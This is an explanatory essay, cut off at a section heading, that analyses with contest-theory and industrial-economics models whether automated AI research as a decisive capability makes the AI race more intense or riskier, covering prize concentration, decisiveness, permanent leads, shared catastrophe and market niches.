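# Whether One Decisive Capability Makes the AI Race More Intense and Riskier

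## The question and the parts of a contest

An AI race is a competition among developers to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. In late 2026 the leading developers earn money in many markets, including chatbots for the public, coding tools for programmers and model access for other businesses, and a firm that trails in one market can still do well in another. But they are all also trying to automate AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028, Anthropic reports that its model Claude already leads part of its research and development under human supervision, and Elon Musk has said that at his company xAI humans are "gradually getting less and less in the loop", as ABC News reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff at its AI laboratory, DeepMind, that the real prize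 is AI that trains the next AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Sergey Brin commits DeepMind to a Claude catch up*.

Several developers can prosper at the same time if the many markets matter most, but if automated research matters most, the first developer to achieve it may end up ahead in all the other markets too. Automated research would then be a decisive capability, meaning an ability of AI systems that wins most of the total prize for whoever leads in it. The question is whether a race for one decisive capability is more intense than a race spread over many markets, and whether it is riskier.

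Whether a race is more intense and whether it is riskier are separate questions. Racing intensity is the total effort that competitors put in, or the speed of development that results. Risk is the chance that the resulting systems do serious harm. It depends on both racing intensity and safety investment, which is the compute, staff and time that developers devote to reducing the chance of harm instead of gaining capability. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides all its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The laboratory can therefore speed up the race by moving computing power from customers to capability research, without cutting safety investment.

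A slower race is also not always safer. In Gan's model, delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. If all the danger came from models in use, at a rate that did not rise with their capability, slowing down would increase the total danger.

Recent proposals also differ in whether they address speed or safety. In a July 2026 statement reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, staff of the major Western AI companies asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two months later, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Gan points out, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

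### Effort, prize and the odds of winning

Economists study races of this kind with contest theory. *An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of Beviá and Corchón's textbook, defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for one or more prizes by taking costly actions. In an election campaign, for example, two parties buy advertising to win office, and the losing party does not get its money back. In ordinary trade, by contrast, a buyer who fails to agree on a price keeps the money. A competitor's effort is what it spends to win, which for an AI developer means money, computing power and staff time.

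In Beviá and Corchón's basic model, the prize is fixed and the losers get nothing. A contestant's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus what it spends. Parts of this model fit AI only loosely. A firm that loses the race can recover some of its spending by using the data centres it built to serve customers. The prize may also grow with the contestants' effort, a possibility that Beviá and Corchón mention but leave out of the basic model.

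The chance of winning comes from the contest success function, the rule that turns everyone's efforts into everyone's odds. Two forms of it are common. The ratio form, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

where xᵢ is the effort of contestant i, pᵢ is its chance of winning, and the exponent r sets how much a lead in effort is worth. Suppose one party spends 60 million dollars on its campaign and the other 40 million. With r at 1 the odds simply follow the money, and the bigger spender wins 60 per cent of the time. With r at 2 that rises to 69 per cent and with r at 4 to 84 per cent. At zero, spending makes no difference and the election is a coin toss. As r grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win, a limiting case that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, identified with an old mathematical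 model of battle in which the larger force always prevails.

Decisiveness is the name for what r measures: how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning.

Hirshleifer's own proposal was the difference form, in which only the size of the lead counts. For two contestants it is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

and here k sets the decisiveness. With k at 0.04 and budgets in millions of dollars, the party that spends 60 against 40 again wins about 69 per cent of the time. Now let both parties spend 100 million more. Under the difference form nothing changes, since the lead is still 20 million. Under the ratio form, with r at 2, the same lead is now small beside the total, and the bigger spender's chance drops to 57 per cent.

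The two forms also differ when one side spends nothing. If its rival spends 60 million, that side has no chance of winning under the ratio form and about an 8 per cent chance under the difference form. Hirshleifer thought the difference form's result suited real conflicts, where the beaten side seldom loses everything because information is imperfect and winners tire. Since spending nothing still leaves some chance of winning, a weaker competitor may sensibly give up under the difference form, which never happens under the ratio form in his two-sided model.

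Neither form is right for every race. In his survey, *The theory of contests*, Corchón objects to difference forms because the odds depend on the units of measurement. If spending is measured in cents instead of dollars and k stays the same, the same campaign has different odds. For AI, the choice depends largely on what a lead consists of. If having twice a rival's computing power gives the same advantage whatever the scale of the race, the ratio form fits better. If being three months ahead is what matters, a difference in dates is the natural measure. Gan lets the odds depend on the dates at which laboratories arrive, with a parameter for decisiveness that he calls contest sensitivity.

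The number p in the formulas is also ambiguous, because it can be a chance of winning the whole prize or a share of a prize that the contestants divide, as firms divide a market. Beviá and Corchón treat the two readings as interchangeable in most settings, because a contestant that cares only about its average return would behave the same way under both. The exception is contests that unfold over time and in which a contestant can go bankrupt. This may well apply to developers that borrow heavily to build data centres. Such a firm could service its debt with a 30 per cent share of the market, but if it instead had a 30 per cent chance of winning the whole market, it would usually end up with nothing.

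### What "winner-take-all" can mean

People who call the AI race winner-take-all may mean any of three different changes. In a hypothetical race, AI is worth 300 billion dollars a year and three developers compete for it.

Prize concentration is how much of the total reward goes to the winner and how much to the others. For example, a single contest might pay 150 billion to the leader, 100 billion to the runner-up and 50 billion to the last. If the leader instead gets the full 300 billion and the others get nothing, prize concentration has gone up.

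Or the 300 billion might be split across three separate markets of 100 billion each. A developer could then lose two of them and still do very well in its niche, a market where a firm can profit without leading in the others. If a single capability decides all three markets, the separate contests become one. This can happen even if customers, products and prices stay separate, because progress made for one market can improve a firm's position in the others, an effect called a spillover. If spillovers are strong enough, the developer that wins one market wins them all.

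Finally, a small lead can count for more while the prizes and the number of contests stay the same. This is a rise in decisiveness, as in the move from 60 to 84 per cent in the campaign example.

A contest can easily have a high degree of prize concentration or decisiveness without a high degree of the other. A raffle gives the whole prize to one ticket, but it isn't very decisive, because a person who buys twice as many tickets as anyone else is only twice as likely to win. An Olympic sprint final is decisive, since a hundredth of a second can settle the order, but its prizes are less concentrated because the runners in second and third place also get medals.

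The changes need not affect effort in the same way, and economists disagree even about prize concentration, the best studied of them. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, found that more unequal prizes always lower effort when competitors are equally able and each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, let ability vary and found that greater inequality can raise or lower effort, depending on how likely contestants are to be efficient. When costs rise in proportion to effort, or more slowly, giving everything to the winner produces the most effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, showed that a single prize maximizes total effort when extreme luck is rare, but that sharing the prize does better when extreme luck is common, as it is in sales of innovative products.

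The effect of merging contests is harder to isolate. Fang and colleagues also found that scaling a contest up discourages effort, and they apply their results to promotions, which a company can decide within each division or across the whole firm. A firm-wide contest still offers several promotions. If one capability decided every AI market, there would probably be both fewer contests and fewer winners, so the promotion result covers only part of the change.

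### Automated research as the prize

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and research that produce better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* splits the work of building a leading model into these two parts. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Anthropic reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing goals. OpenAI's records suggest a similar gap. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers gave coding agents more work at every stage of research during 2026, but the agents still rarely did high-level planning.

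Recursive self-improvement goes further, with AI systems designing and building their own, more capable successors. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 1966 prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which an ultraintelligent machine would design still better ones. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that nobody had reached recursive self-improvement and that it was not inevitable.

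Announcements about AI self-improvement are hard to compare because companies use the term differently. ABC News noted that some apply it to any feedback from AI on improving a model, and others only to a process that runs without people. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who was using the broader sense when he called self-improvement "a present phenomenon". A developer can truthfully claim self-improvement in that sense while its staff still make every important choice.

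Automated research is a candidate for the decisive capability because it might let a lead grow by itself. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, describes a loop in which a system good enough at AI development designs a more powerful version of itself, and that version, being better at AI development, can design a more powerful one again.

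Gan assumes that it takes 18 months at full speed to get from an AI model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because research speeds up along the way, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival on the same path but three months behind would be only halfway there when the leader finished. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast, and AI could speed up research less than he assumes. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and a shortage of chips or electricity would also slow a leader down.

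Coding is the capability usually expected to lead to AI that can improve AI. Most of the engineering in AI development is coding, and Anthropic describes even the research as largely scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In his memo, Brin named coding as the capability that would take Google's model, Gemini, to AI that trains AI, and Google set up a special team to work on it. Heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* describes the team's long-term goal as "AI takeoff", an AI that can improve itself.

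But coding is also profitable, and Woo, in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team Amid Struggle to Catch Up*, describes the same team as an attempt to catch Anthropic in the most lucrative uses of AI. So a developer that spends heavily on coding may be pursuing the decisive capability or just a large and profitable market, and we cannot tell which from its spending alone. Researchers also disagree about how far the present trend will go. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, note that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, but that only some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming.

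There are three views on whether a single decisive capability intensifies the race. The first is that it makes developers race harder and put less into safety, because coming second is worth so little. The second is that many profitable niches soften the rivalry, because a firm that can profit from its own market has less reason to rush or cut corners. The third is that a concentrated prize can weaken a race, because competitors tend to reduce their effort when winning looks unlikely. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

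## The case that one decisive capability intensifies the race

Firms spend more on a race when the prize is larger and when spending has more influence on who wins. A decisive capability could increase both. For equal competitors, the ratio-form contest model gives a formula for how much each increase adds to spending.

### What equal rivals spend

Take n firms with the same costs that compete for a single prize worth V. With decisiveness r, a firm that spends xᵢ expects a profit of

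V × xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ) − xᵢ

The firms are in equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs the same. At that point one more dollar of spending must bring in exactly one dollar of expected prize money. If it brought in more, the firm would spend more, and if it brought in less, the firm would cut back. Differentiating the first term with respect to xᵢ gives the value of the extra dollar, so in equilibrium

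V × r × xᵢʳ⁻¹ × (the rivals' sum of xʳ) / (the whole sum of xʳ)² = 1

Corchón proves that when r is at most 1, identical firms have only one equilibrium, and that they all spend the same amount in it. Call that amount x. The rivals' sum is then (n − 1)xʳ and the whole sum is nxʳ. Most of the powers of x cancel, which leaves

V × r(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1

and therefore

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Total spending is n times as much, or r(n − 1)V / n.

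With three firms and a prize of 90 billion dollars, the formula gives these results:

| Decisiveness (r) | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 billion | 30 billion | 20 billion |
| 1 | 20 billion | 60 billion | 10 billion |
| 1.5 | 30 billion | 90 billion | 0 |

Each firm wins a third of the time in every row, so the extra spending doesn't improve any firm's chances, but no firm can safely cut back alone. With r at 1, if one firm spent 15 billion while its rivals each spent 20 billion, its chance of winning would fall from 33 to 27 per cent and its expected profit from 10 billion to about 9.5 billion.

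The formula holds for r up to n/(n − 1), according to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), which builds on earlier proofs. That limit is 2 for two firms and 1.5 for three. Above it, firms following the formula would spend more than they could expect to win. With r at 2, each of the three firms would spend 40 billion for a one-in-three chance of winning 90 billion, so a firm would do better to stay out.

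Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that two competitors above the limit vary their spending at random, and that their combined spending, on average, never exceeds the prize. This helped explain an experiment by Millner and Pratt in which people competed in pairs for eight dollars. With r at 1, the pairs spent an average of 56 per cent of the prize, close to the 50 per cent that the formula predicts. With r at 3, they spent 84 per cent, much more than in the less decisive contest but well below the 150 per cent that the formula would wrongly give.

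### When the biggest spender always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder gets the prize and all the bidders pay. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that no fixed set of bids can be stable in such an auction. If the top bidders are tied, any of them can win outright by bidding a dollar more. If one bidder is clearly ahead, it could bid less and still win, and a bidder that expects to lose would rather pay nothing.

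The bidders therefore have to be unpredictable. In Hillman and Samet's equilibrium, the chance that a firm spends no more than x is

(x / V)^(1/(n − 1))

For three firms and a prize of 90 billion, the probability that a given rival spends less than x billion is the square root of x/90. A firm that spends 40 billion therefore beats any given rival with a probability of two-thirds and both rivals with a probability of four-ninths. Four-ninths of 90 billion is 40 billion, so the firm breaks even on average. It would also break even on average with any other amount between zero and 90 billion, so the firms are willing to choose among these amounts at random.

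If every firm breaks even on average, the firms together must spend as much as they win on average. In the example, they spend an average of 30 billion each, which adds up to the full 90 billion. A particular race can cost much more or less. The average total is the same with two firms or ten, because each firm spends less when it has more rivals.

Hillman and Samet add that competitors spend less when they dislike risk or must pay a minimum amount to take part. Both conditions could apply to AI, where a firm must pay for a lot of computing power before it can compete. Full exhaustion of the prize is therefore better read as an upper limit than a prediction.

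With three equal firms, average total spending already reaches that limit at r = 1.5. Beyond that point, making the contest more decisive does not raise spending, and only a bigger prize can.

### A bigger prize and a more valuable lead

A decisive capability can enlarge the prize because the winner also gains the markets it opens up. The first developer to automate AI research might use that automation to build better products for law firms, drug companies and banks, including products that nobody sells yet. If these products doubled the prize in the example from 90 to 180 billion, total spending at r = 0.5 would also double, from 30 to 60 billion.

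This argument holds only if the new prize is worth more than the combined value of the separate prizes the firms were already competing for. Under the formula, merging several contests into one leaves total spending unchanged if the firms and the decisiveness stay the same.

A prize is also worth more if the winner keeps it for longer. If leading the market brings in 30 billion dollars a year, a lead that lasts three years before rivals catch up is worth 90 billion, as before, while one that lasts ten years is worth 300 billion (ignoring interest). With r at 1, three firms would spend a total of 60 billion trying to win the first prize and 200 billion trying to win the second.

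A decisive capability can also raise r, because if a lead grows by itself, a small amount of extra effort now is more likely to settle the race. The formula multiplies r by the prize, V, so doubling the prize and raising r from 0.5 to 1.5 would increase total spending sixfold, from 30 billion to 180 billion.

It is still unclear how much a lead in the AI race determines who wins. Gan sets the contest sensitivity in his model so that a laboratory one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the commercial prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. By the same formula, a three-month lead raises the chance only to about 38 per cent. On these numbers, the race is far from winner-take-all, and a decisive capability could make it much more so.

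A larger prize can also attract more competitors. Corchón considers firms that can either join the contest or earn a steady return elsewhere. If that return is 10 billion dollars and r is 1, a prize of 90 billion attracts three firms, which spend 60 billion in total. A prize four times as large, 360 billion, attracts six firms, which spend five times as much, 300 billion. Newcomers to frontier AI would need chips, data centres and experienced researchers, so entry would be slower than in this model, but large companies that already own data centres could plausibly join.

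### How a lead could become permanent

The contest formula takes the size of the prize as given. Anyone arguing that the prize for leading in AI could be enormous and lasting must explain why rivals would not catch up. Sytsma (2026) offers several reasons in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. He models two economies, a leader and a follower, that both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can do. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself, so that the gap keeps widening and the follower cannot close it in time to matter.

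Sytsma tracks the gaps between the two economies in technology (how good their AI systems are), deployment (how widely they use these systems) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy to run them). The leader starts with a temporary advantage of 3 to 24 months. The gaps then either shrink, as the follower copies and invests, or grow through one of three mechanisms.

One is an intelligence explosion, which happens if a technology gap increases its own rate of growth by more than imitation reduces it.

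The development flywheel can work even if technology leads tend to fade. Wider use of AI generates data and experience, which improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. Let b be the strength of the effect of deployment on technology, and c the strength of the effect of technology on deployment. If left alone, the technology gap changes at a rate a and the deployment gap at a rate d, both negative when the gaps fade. The lead grows if

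b × c > a × d

If both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. Feedback of 0.25 in each direction gives 0.0625, which is larger, so the leader keeps pulling away.

A hardware moat can form when a shortage of chips or electricity limits how much AI each economy can use. The richer leader buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from running it and becomes richer still. Here the condition is

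b × m > a × (h + m)

where m is how strongly extra income raises investment in hardware and h is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. If the technology and hardware gaps both fade at 0.2 a year and m is 0.1, the lead grows once b exceeds 0.2. A shortage that at first holds the leader back can therefore end up protecting it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In roughly a fifth, the two economies returned to balance. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, between 39 and 62 per cent ended with the leader at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was still widening, but slowly, and the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average. A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common but hardly changed how often the economies returned to balance, which depended on the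 strength of the feedback.

These percentages are not probabilities. An intelligence explosion was present in 96 per cent of the extreme outcomes, but Sytsma's assumptions made it common from the start. He drew the growth rate of the technology gap evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so technology leads reinforced themselves in about five out of eight draws, even before any other feedback. To get the upper end of the range, he started with an estimate that automated research could speed up software progress about fourfold. He then assumed that half of this progress counts towards the quality of AI and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals copy the rest. He chose the quarter for simplicity, although how much rivals can copy is the point in dispute.

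The model also leaves out failures of alignment and control, and it describes national economies rather than firms. Firms in the same country hire each other's staff, buy chips from the same suppliers and sell to the same customers, so a gap between two firms may close faster than a gap between two national economies.

Still, the simulations give a competitor that believes in an intelligence explosion a reason to spend early. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower responds only once the leader is five times richer. The strongest package of measures, which slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 per cent of cases with one. A competitor that expects such an explosion cannot plan to wait, see who is ahead and then catch up. However, Sytsma's model does not include a decision about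 how hard to race. It can support the claim that the prize, V, is large, but the claim that a large prize leads to high spending still comes from contest theory.

### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors racing to be first will not slow down, however large a catastrophe the winner's AI could cause.

In Tan's model, two players decide whether to deploy AGI first or to follow. Deploying costs I. With probability q the system works as intended and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

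Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines and drops out of the comparison. What remains is

V > I / ((1 − 2S)q)

Suppose AGI is worth 50 to the leader and nothing to the follower, and deploying it costs the leader 10. It has an 80 per cent chance of working safely and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each player loses 200. The leader then expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so both want to be first even though the winner expects a loss too. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the expected losses are 170 and 200, so leading is still better by 30.

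Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse, because AGI would have to be worth more to justify the risk while the incentive to be first stays the same.

The incentive can even grow if each player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. In the example, if a player thinks its rival's system has only a 70 per cent chance of working safely, its advantage from leading rises from 30 to 50. When players hold these beliefs, a worse potential catastrophe makes the race more urgent. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

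The result depends on assuming that a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever deploys, and that a player can only lead or follow. If a player holds back, its rival deploys anyway at the same risk, so holding back protects nobody. But if neither player in the example deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 10. Tan excludes this outcome because he is describing a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will go ahead.

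Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose between restraint and racing before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected cost of misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first, so a larger catastrophe does help to prevent a race. The two models differ in whether the players can still stop together. When staff of the Western AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development in July 2026, they were in effect asking governments to keep that option open. Tan's model shows what competitors may do if they believe they can no longer stop together, but it does not establish that AI developers are in that position.

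In the example, a more concentrated prize also leads players to deploy AGI earlier. When the winner takes all, they start to deploy as soon as AGI is worth 12.5. If the follower were sure of a quarter of the value, they would wait until it was worth 25. If the follower's share were about 44 per cent, they would wait until AGI was valuable enough to justify the risk to both players together. With an equal split, neither player would gain anything from going first.

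### When the argument holds

The argument for a more intense race is strongest when the rivals are nearly equal. Corchón's results for unequal competitors show that inequality can reduce total spending. In the example with a prize of 90 billion and r at 1, three equal firms together spend 60 billion. If one firm's costs are twice those of the other two, it drops out, and the remaining two together spend 45 billion. A decisive capability could put one developer clearly ahead, and a weaker rival might then stop trying instead of racing harder.

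The argument also requires a prize that the competitors cannot share. If a firm can earn good profits in second place, it is racing only for the difference between those profits and the winner's. A leader with a superior automated AI researcher could keep it to itself and use it only to improve its own models, which would make the prize hard to share. But the leader could also sell access to it, as AI companies do with their current models, and rivals would then get some of the benefit.

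Finally, the lead has to last. Sytsma acknowledges in his short summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that commanding technological leads have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma replies that a rival can catch up in model quality and still be behind in deployment and hardware. This is fair for national economies, but it shifts the argument away from a single decisive capability. If the lasting advantage comes from data centres and customers, the first developer to automate research may win much less than the whole prize.

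## The case that many profitable niches soften rivalry

A developer with loyal customers may not need to win the race for the next capability. If law firms will keep buying its models whatever happens in coding, it can leave coding to its rivals and still do well. This reasoning comes from industrial economics, the study of how firms compete within markets. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) say it is a basic principle of the field that firms sell different products to soften price competition.

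### Why a firm might choose the worse product

The classic model comes from Shaked and Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982). Firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose their product's quality, then set a price. All buyers prefer better quality, but richer buyers will pay more for it. Quality costs nothing to produce, so a firm can't save money by selling something worse.

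Even so, if two firms enter, one chooses the highest possible quality and the other chooses a lower one. Suppose buyers' incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 30, and a buyer's satisfaction is the product's quality multiplied by the income left after paying. The best possible product has a quality of 2, and buying nothing counts as a quality of 1. Once the first firm has chosen 2, the second earns most by choosing 1.25. The better product then sells for 6.25 and the worse one for 2, and one buyer in six takes the worse one.

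If the second firm raised its quality to 1.9, it would still attract only one buyer in six, but the two prices would fall to about 0.83 and 0.18. When two products are nearly the same, buyers take the cheaper one, so each firm has to undercut the other. The second firm would lose more than nine-tenths of its revenue by improving its product, and the first would lose almost seven-eighths.

The softening disappears when there are three firms. Shaked and Sutton assume that the richest buyer earns between two and four times as much as the poorest, which leaves room for only two products. A third, lower-quality product would find no buyers even if it were free. To avoid that position, all three firms choose the top quality, and competition drives their prices to zero. Firms foresee this, so only two enter. A wider range of incomes leaves room for more products, but Shaked and Sutton could not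 prove that firms would then choose different qualities, as two firms do.

This models a price war, not a race. In the example, the better firm earns about 104 and the other about 7, but the model doesn't determine which firm is better. If research decided this, the firms would be racing for a difference of about 97. With near-identical products, the difference would be only about 13. Softer price competition lets the runner-up earn a profit, but it also makes first place worth more. Niches would calm a race only if each firm were the best at something different.

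### Splitting the prize

In the contest formula with r at 1, three equal firms together spend 60 billion dollars competing for a prize of 90 billion. If the prize instead consists of three separate markets worth 30 billion each, perhaps coding, office work and drug research, the formula applies to each market separately, and each of the n firms in a market can expect a profit of 30 / n² billion.

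If all three firms compete in all three markets, together they spend 20 billion in each, for the same total of 60 billion. Splitting the prize lowers a firm's chance of winning nothing from 67 per cent in a single contest to 30 per cent in three independent ones. But a firm that cares only about its average profit spends as much as before.

If only two firms compete in each market, total spending falls to 45 billion. If each market has a single specialist, no firm has a rival to outspend.

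| Arrangement | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| One market of 90 billion, three firms | 60 billion | 10 billion |
| Three markets of 30 billion, three firms in each | 60 billion | 10 billion |
| Three markets of 30 billion, two firms in each | 45 billion | 15 billion |
| Three markets of 30 billion, one specialist in each | 0 | 30 billion |
| Three markets of 30 billion, the same effort counts in all of them | 60 billion | 10 billion |

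So specialisation softens the race, but dividing the prize without it has no effect. In the last row, a dollar of research helps a firm equally in all three markets, so specialisation no longer matters and the firms are back in a single contest for 90 billion.

Smaller spillovers also do a lot of damage. Suppose each firm can do research only in its own field, but each dollar of it counts as s dollars in the other two markets. Total spending in equilibrium, in billions, is then

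180 × s(2 + s) / (1 + 2s)²

The three specialists spend about 26 billion when the spillover s is 0.1, 45 billion when it is 0.25, and 56 billion when it is 0.5. A spillover of 0.25 therefore removes three-quarters of the benefit of specialising.

The specialists also need a reason to stay out of each other's markets. A second firm entering a specialist's market could expect a profit of 7.5 billion before the cost of entry, so it would stay out only if entry cost more than that. If entry costs 8 billion, each specialist stays in its own market. But if the three markets merge into one worth 90 billion, even the third firm to enter can expect 10 billion before the entry cost, so the same 8 billion no longer deters any of them, and all three enter and compete.

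A secure market does not in itself give a firm less reason to spend on contests elsewhere. If a firm earns a safe 30 billion from office work whether or not it wins in coding, that income doesn't affect how much it is worth spending on coding. The income does matter if the firm would have to move staff or computing power out of office work to compete, or if its owners would rather protect what they have than gamble. But it does nothing to soften rivalry if the winner in coding could then take over office work, as a decisive capability would allow.

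### When one line of research serves the whole market

Links between markets are central to the economist John Sutton's book *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). Sutton summed up an industry's technology in a number called alpha. Vahaly's review, also titled *Technology and Market Structure*, explains alpha as the extent to which a firm can raise demand for its product by outspending its rivals on research. Alpha depends on how much buyers value the improvements and on how strongly the separate lines of research, and the submarkets they serve, are linked.

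A simple example shows why spending escalates when alpha is high. Suppose buyers spend 90 billion dollars a year in a market, and a firm that spends three times as much on research as the current biggest spender would earn 30 per cent of those sales, or 27 billion. If the biggest spender puts in 5 billion, a rival can spend 15 billion and make a profit of 12 billion, so some firm will do it. Tripling stops being profitable only when the biggest spender reaches 9 billion, because the rival would then have to spend the full 27 billion.

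In a market worth 90 billion, a firm that spends 9 billion on research must earn at least a tenth of the market to cover that spending. The market therefore can't break up into dozens of small firms. If it grows to 900 billion, the minimum research budget grows to 90 billion and the minimum share stays at a tenth. According to Fariñas (2009), in *El análisis de la estructura de los mercados*, existing firms respond to growth by spending more where research or advertising matters a lot. In industries where such spending matters little, growth brings in more firms and each one's share shrinks.

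Now suppose the 90 billion is split equally among ten submarkets, each with its own line of research. Tripling the top research budget in one line wins 30 per cent of that submarket, or 2.7 billion, so escalation there stops once the top budget reaches 0.9 billion. A firm with one per cent of the industry's sales can survive.

Vahaly names colour film as Sutton's example of a high alpha. Photographers wanted much the same things from their film, so a maker that improved its film could take sales from all the others, and a firm that spent little and made poorer film had little to offer. Kodak's laboratories developed the first commercial colour film for amateurs in the 1930s. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, colour film was extremely complex to manufacture, and Kodak and a few competitors refined the process over decades.

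Film-making followed the same pattern. Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* describes how European companies at times supplied half the American cinema market in the 1900s. The cost of competing then escalated as the American market grew, and eight surviving companies came to dominate international production and distribution.

But separate niches don't guarantee a less intense race, because companies can still spend heavily within each one. Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000), a review of Sutton's book by Qing Wang and Nick von Tunzelmann, points out that drug companies are among the biggest spenders on research but count as a low-alpha industry. Success with a heart drug usually does little to help a company sell cancer drugs, so no company can take the whole market, but the race for each drug is still expensive.

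New niches may even increase total research. *A Theory of Market Pioneers* (Mitchell and Skrzypacz, 2011) models researchers who can either overtake the leader in an existing submarket or spend more to open a new one. Opening one can be worthwhile because it spreads a limited pool of researchers over more submarkets, so each leader keeps its position for longer. As submarkets multiply, research per submarket tends to fall, but total research rises. Each new submarket also eases rivalry less than the one before, until nobody opens any more and all research goes into overtaking existing leaders.

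Wang and von Tunzelmann object to Sutton's theory because nobody can measure alpha directly and because the boundaries between technologies do not match those between products. A firm that makes turret lathes for sewing-machine factories may find it easier to supply lathes to bicycle factories than to make grinding tools for its existing customers. AI developers seem similar to the lathe maker, since a model that drafts contracts can also summarise medical records. If so, we can learn little about how many separate contests there are by counting AI products.

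### How the laser niches merged

Separate niches can also merge into one market after decades of little rivalry. *Latent submarket dynamics and industry evolution* (Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, 2014) traces the producers in the US laser industry from 1961 to 2007. The material inside a laser determines the wavelength of its light, which largely determines its uses. Carbon dioxide lasers cut thick metal, excimer lasers treat eyes and helium-neon lasers read barcodes. A better metal cutter was no use to an eye surgeon, so most firms made only one or two types of laser, and a new type usually brought in new customers instead of taking them from other firms.

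Around 1988, engineers found a practical way to power solid-state lasers, which use crystals, with small semiconductor lasers instead of lamps. The new power sources were up to 20 times smaller and made solid-state lasers efficient enough that converting their light to other wavelengths became practical. Solid-state lasers became cheaper and could do the work of several other types. Excluding semiconductor lasers, their share of all lasers produced rose from 2 per cent in 1994 to 40 per cent in 2007.

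The number of US laser producers peaked at 172 in 1996 and fell to 87 by 2007, even though sales were growing faster than before. Buenstorf and Heinisch (2018) note that this shakeout came after 35 years, much later than in most industries.

Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper explain the delay with a model in which research lowers the cost of making each laser. Such research pays only if a firm makes enough lasers, so no firm invests while markets are small and separate. When a technical advance enlarges one market, its biggest firms start to invest, cut their costs and drive out smaller rivals. The price eventually falls so far that buyers in neighbouring markets switch to these lasers, and firms that never competed in the first market lose their customers.

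Patent counts are consistent with this account. Coherent and Spectra Physics, two of the oldest producers, had no patents on wavelength conversion before 1988 and 32 between them afterwards. But patents are only an indirect sign of research spending, which the study did not measure. The merger of niches may not explain all the closures. Many makers of semiconductor lasers left the industry after 2000, even though the new solid-state lasers used semiconductor lasers as parts.

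A maker of helium-neon lasers could be the best in its field and still lose its market to an advance in a different one. This is worrying for AI developers because automated AI research could likewise take the market of a developer in an otherwise safe niche. The laser makers had some time to adapt, since eight years passed between the first practical power sources and the start of the shakeout. A developer whose rival had automated research might have much less time.

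### Whether AI buyers treat models as substitutes

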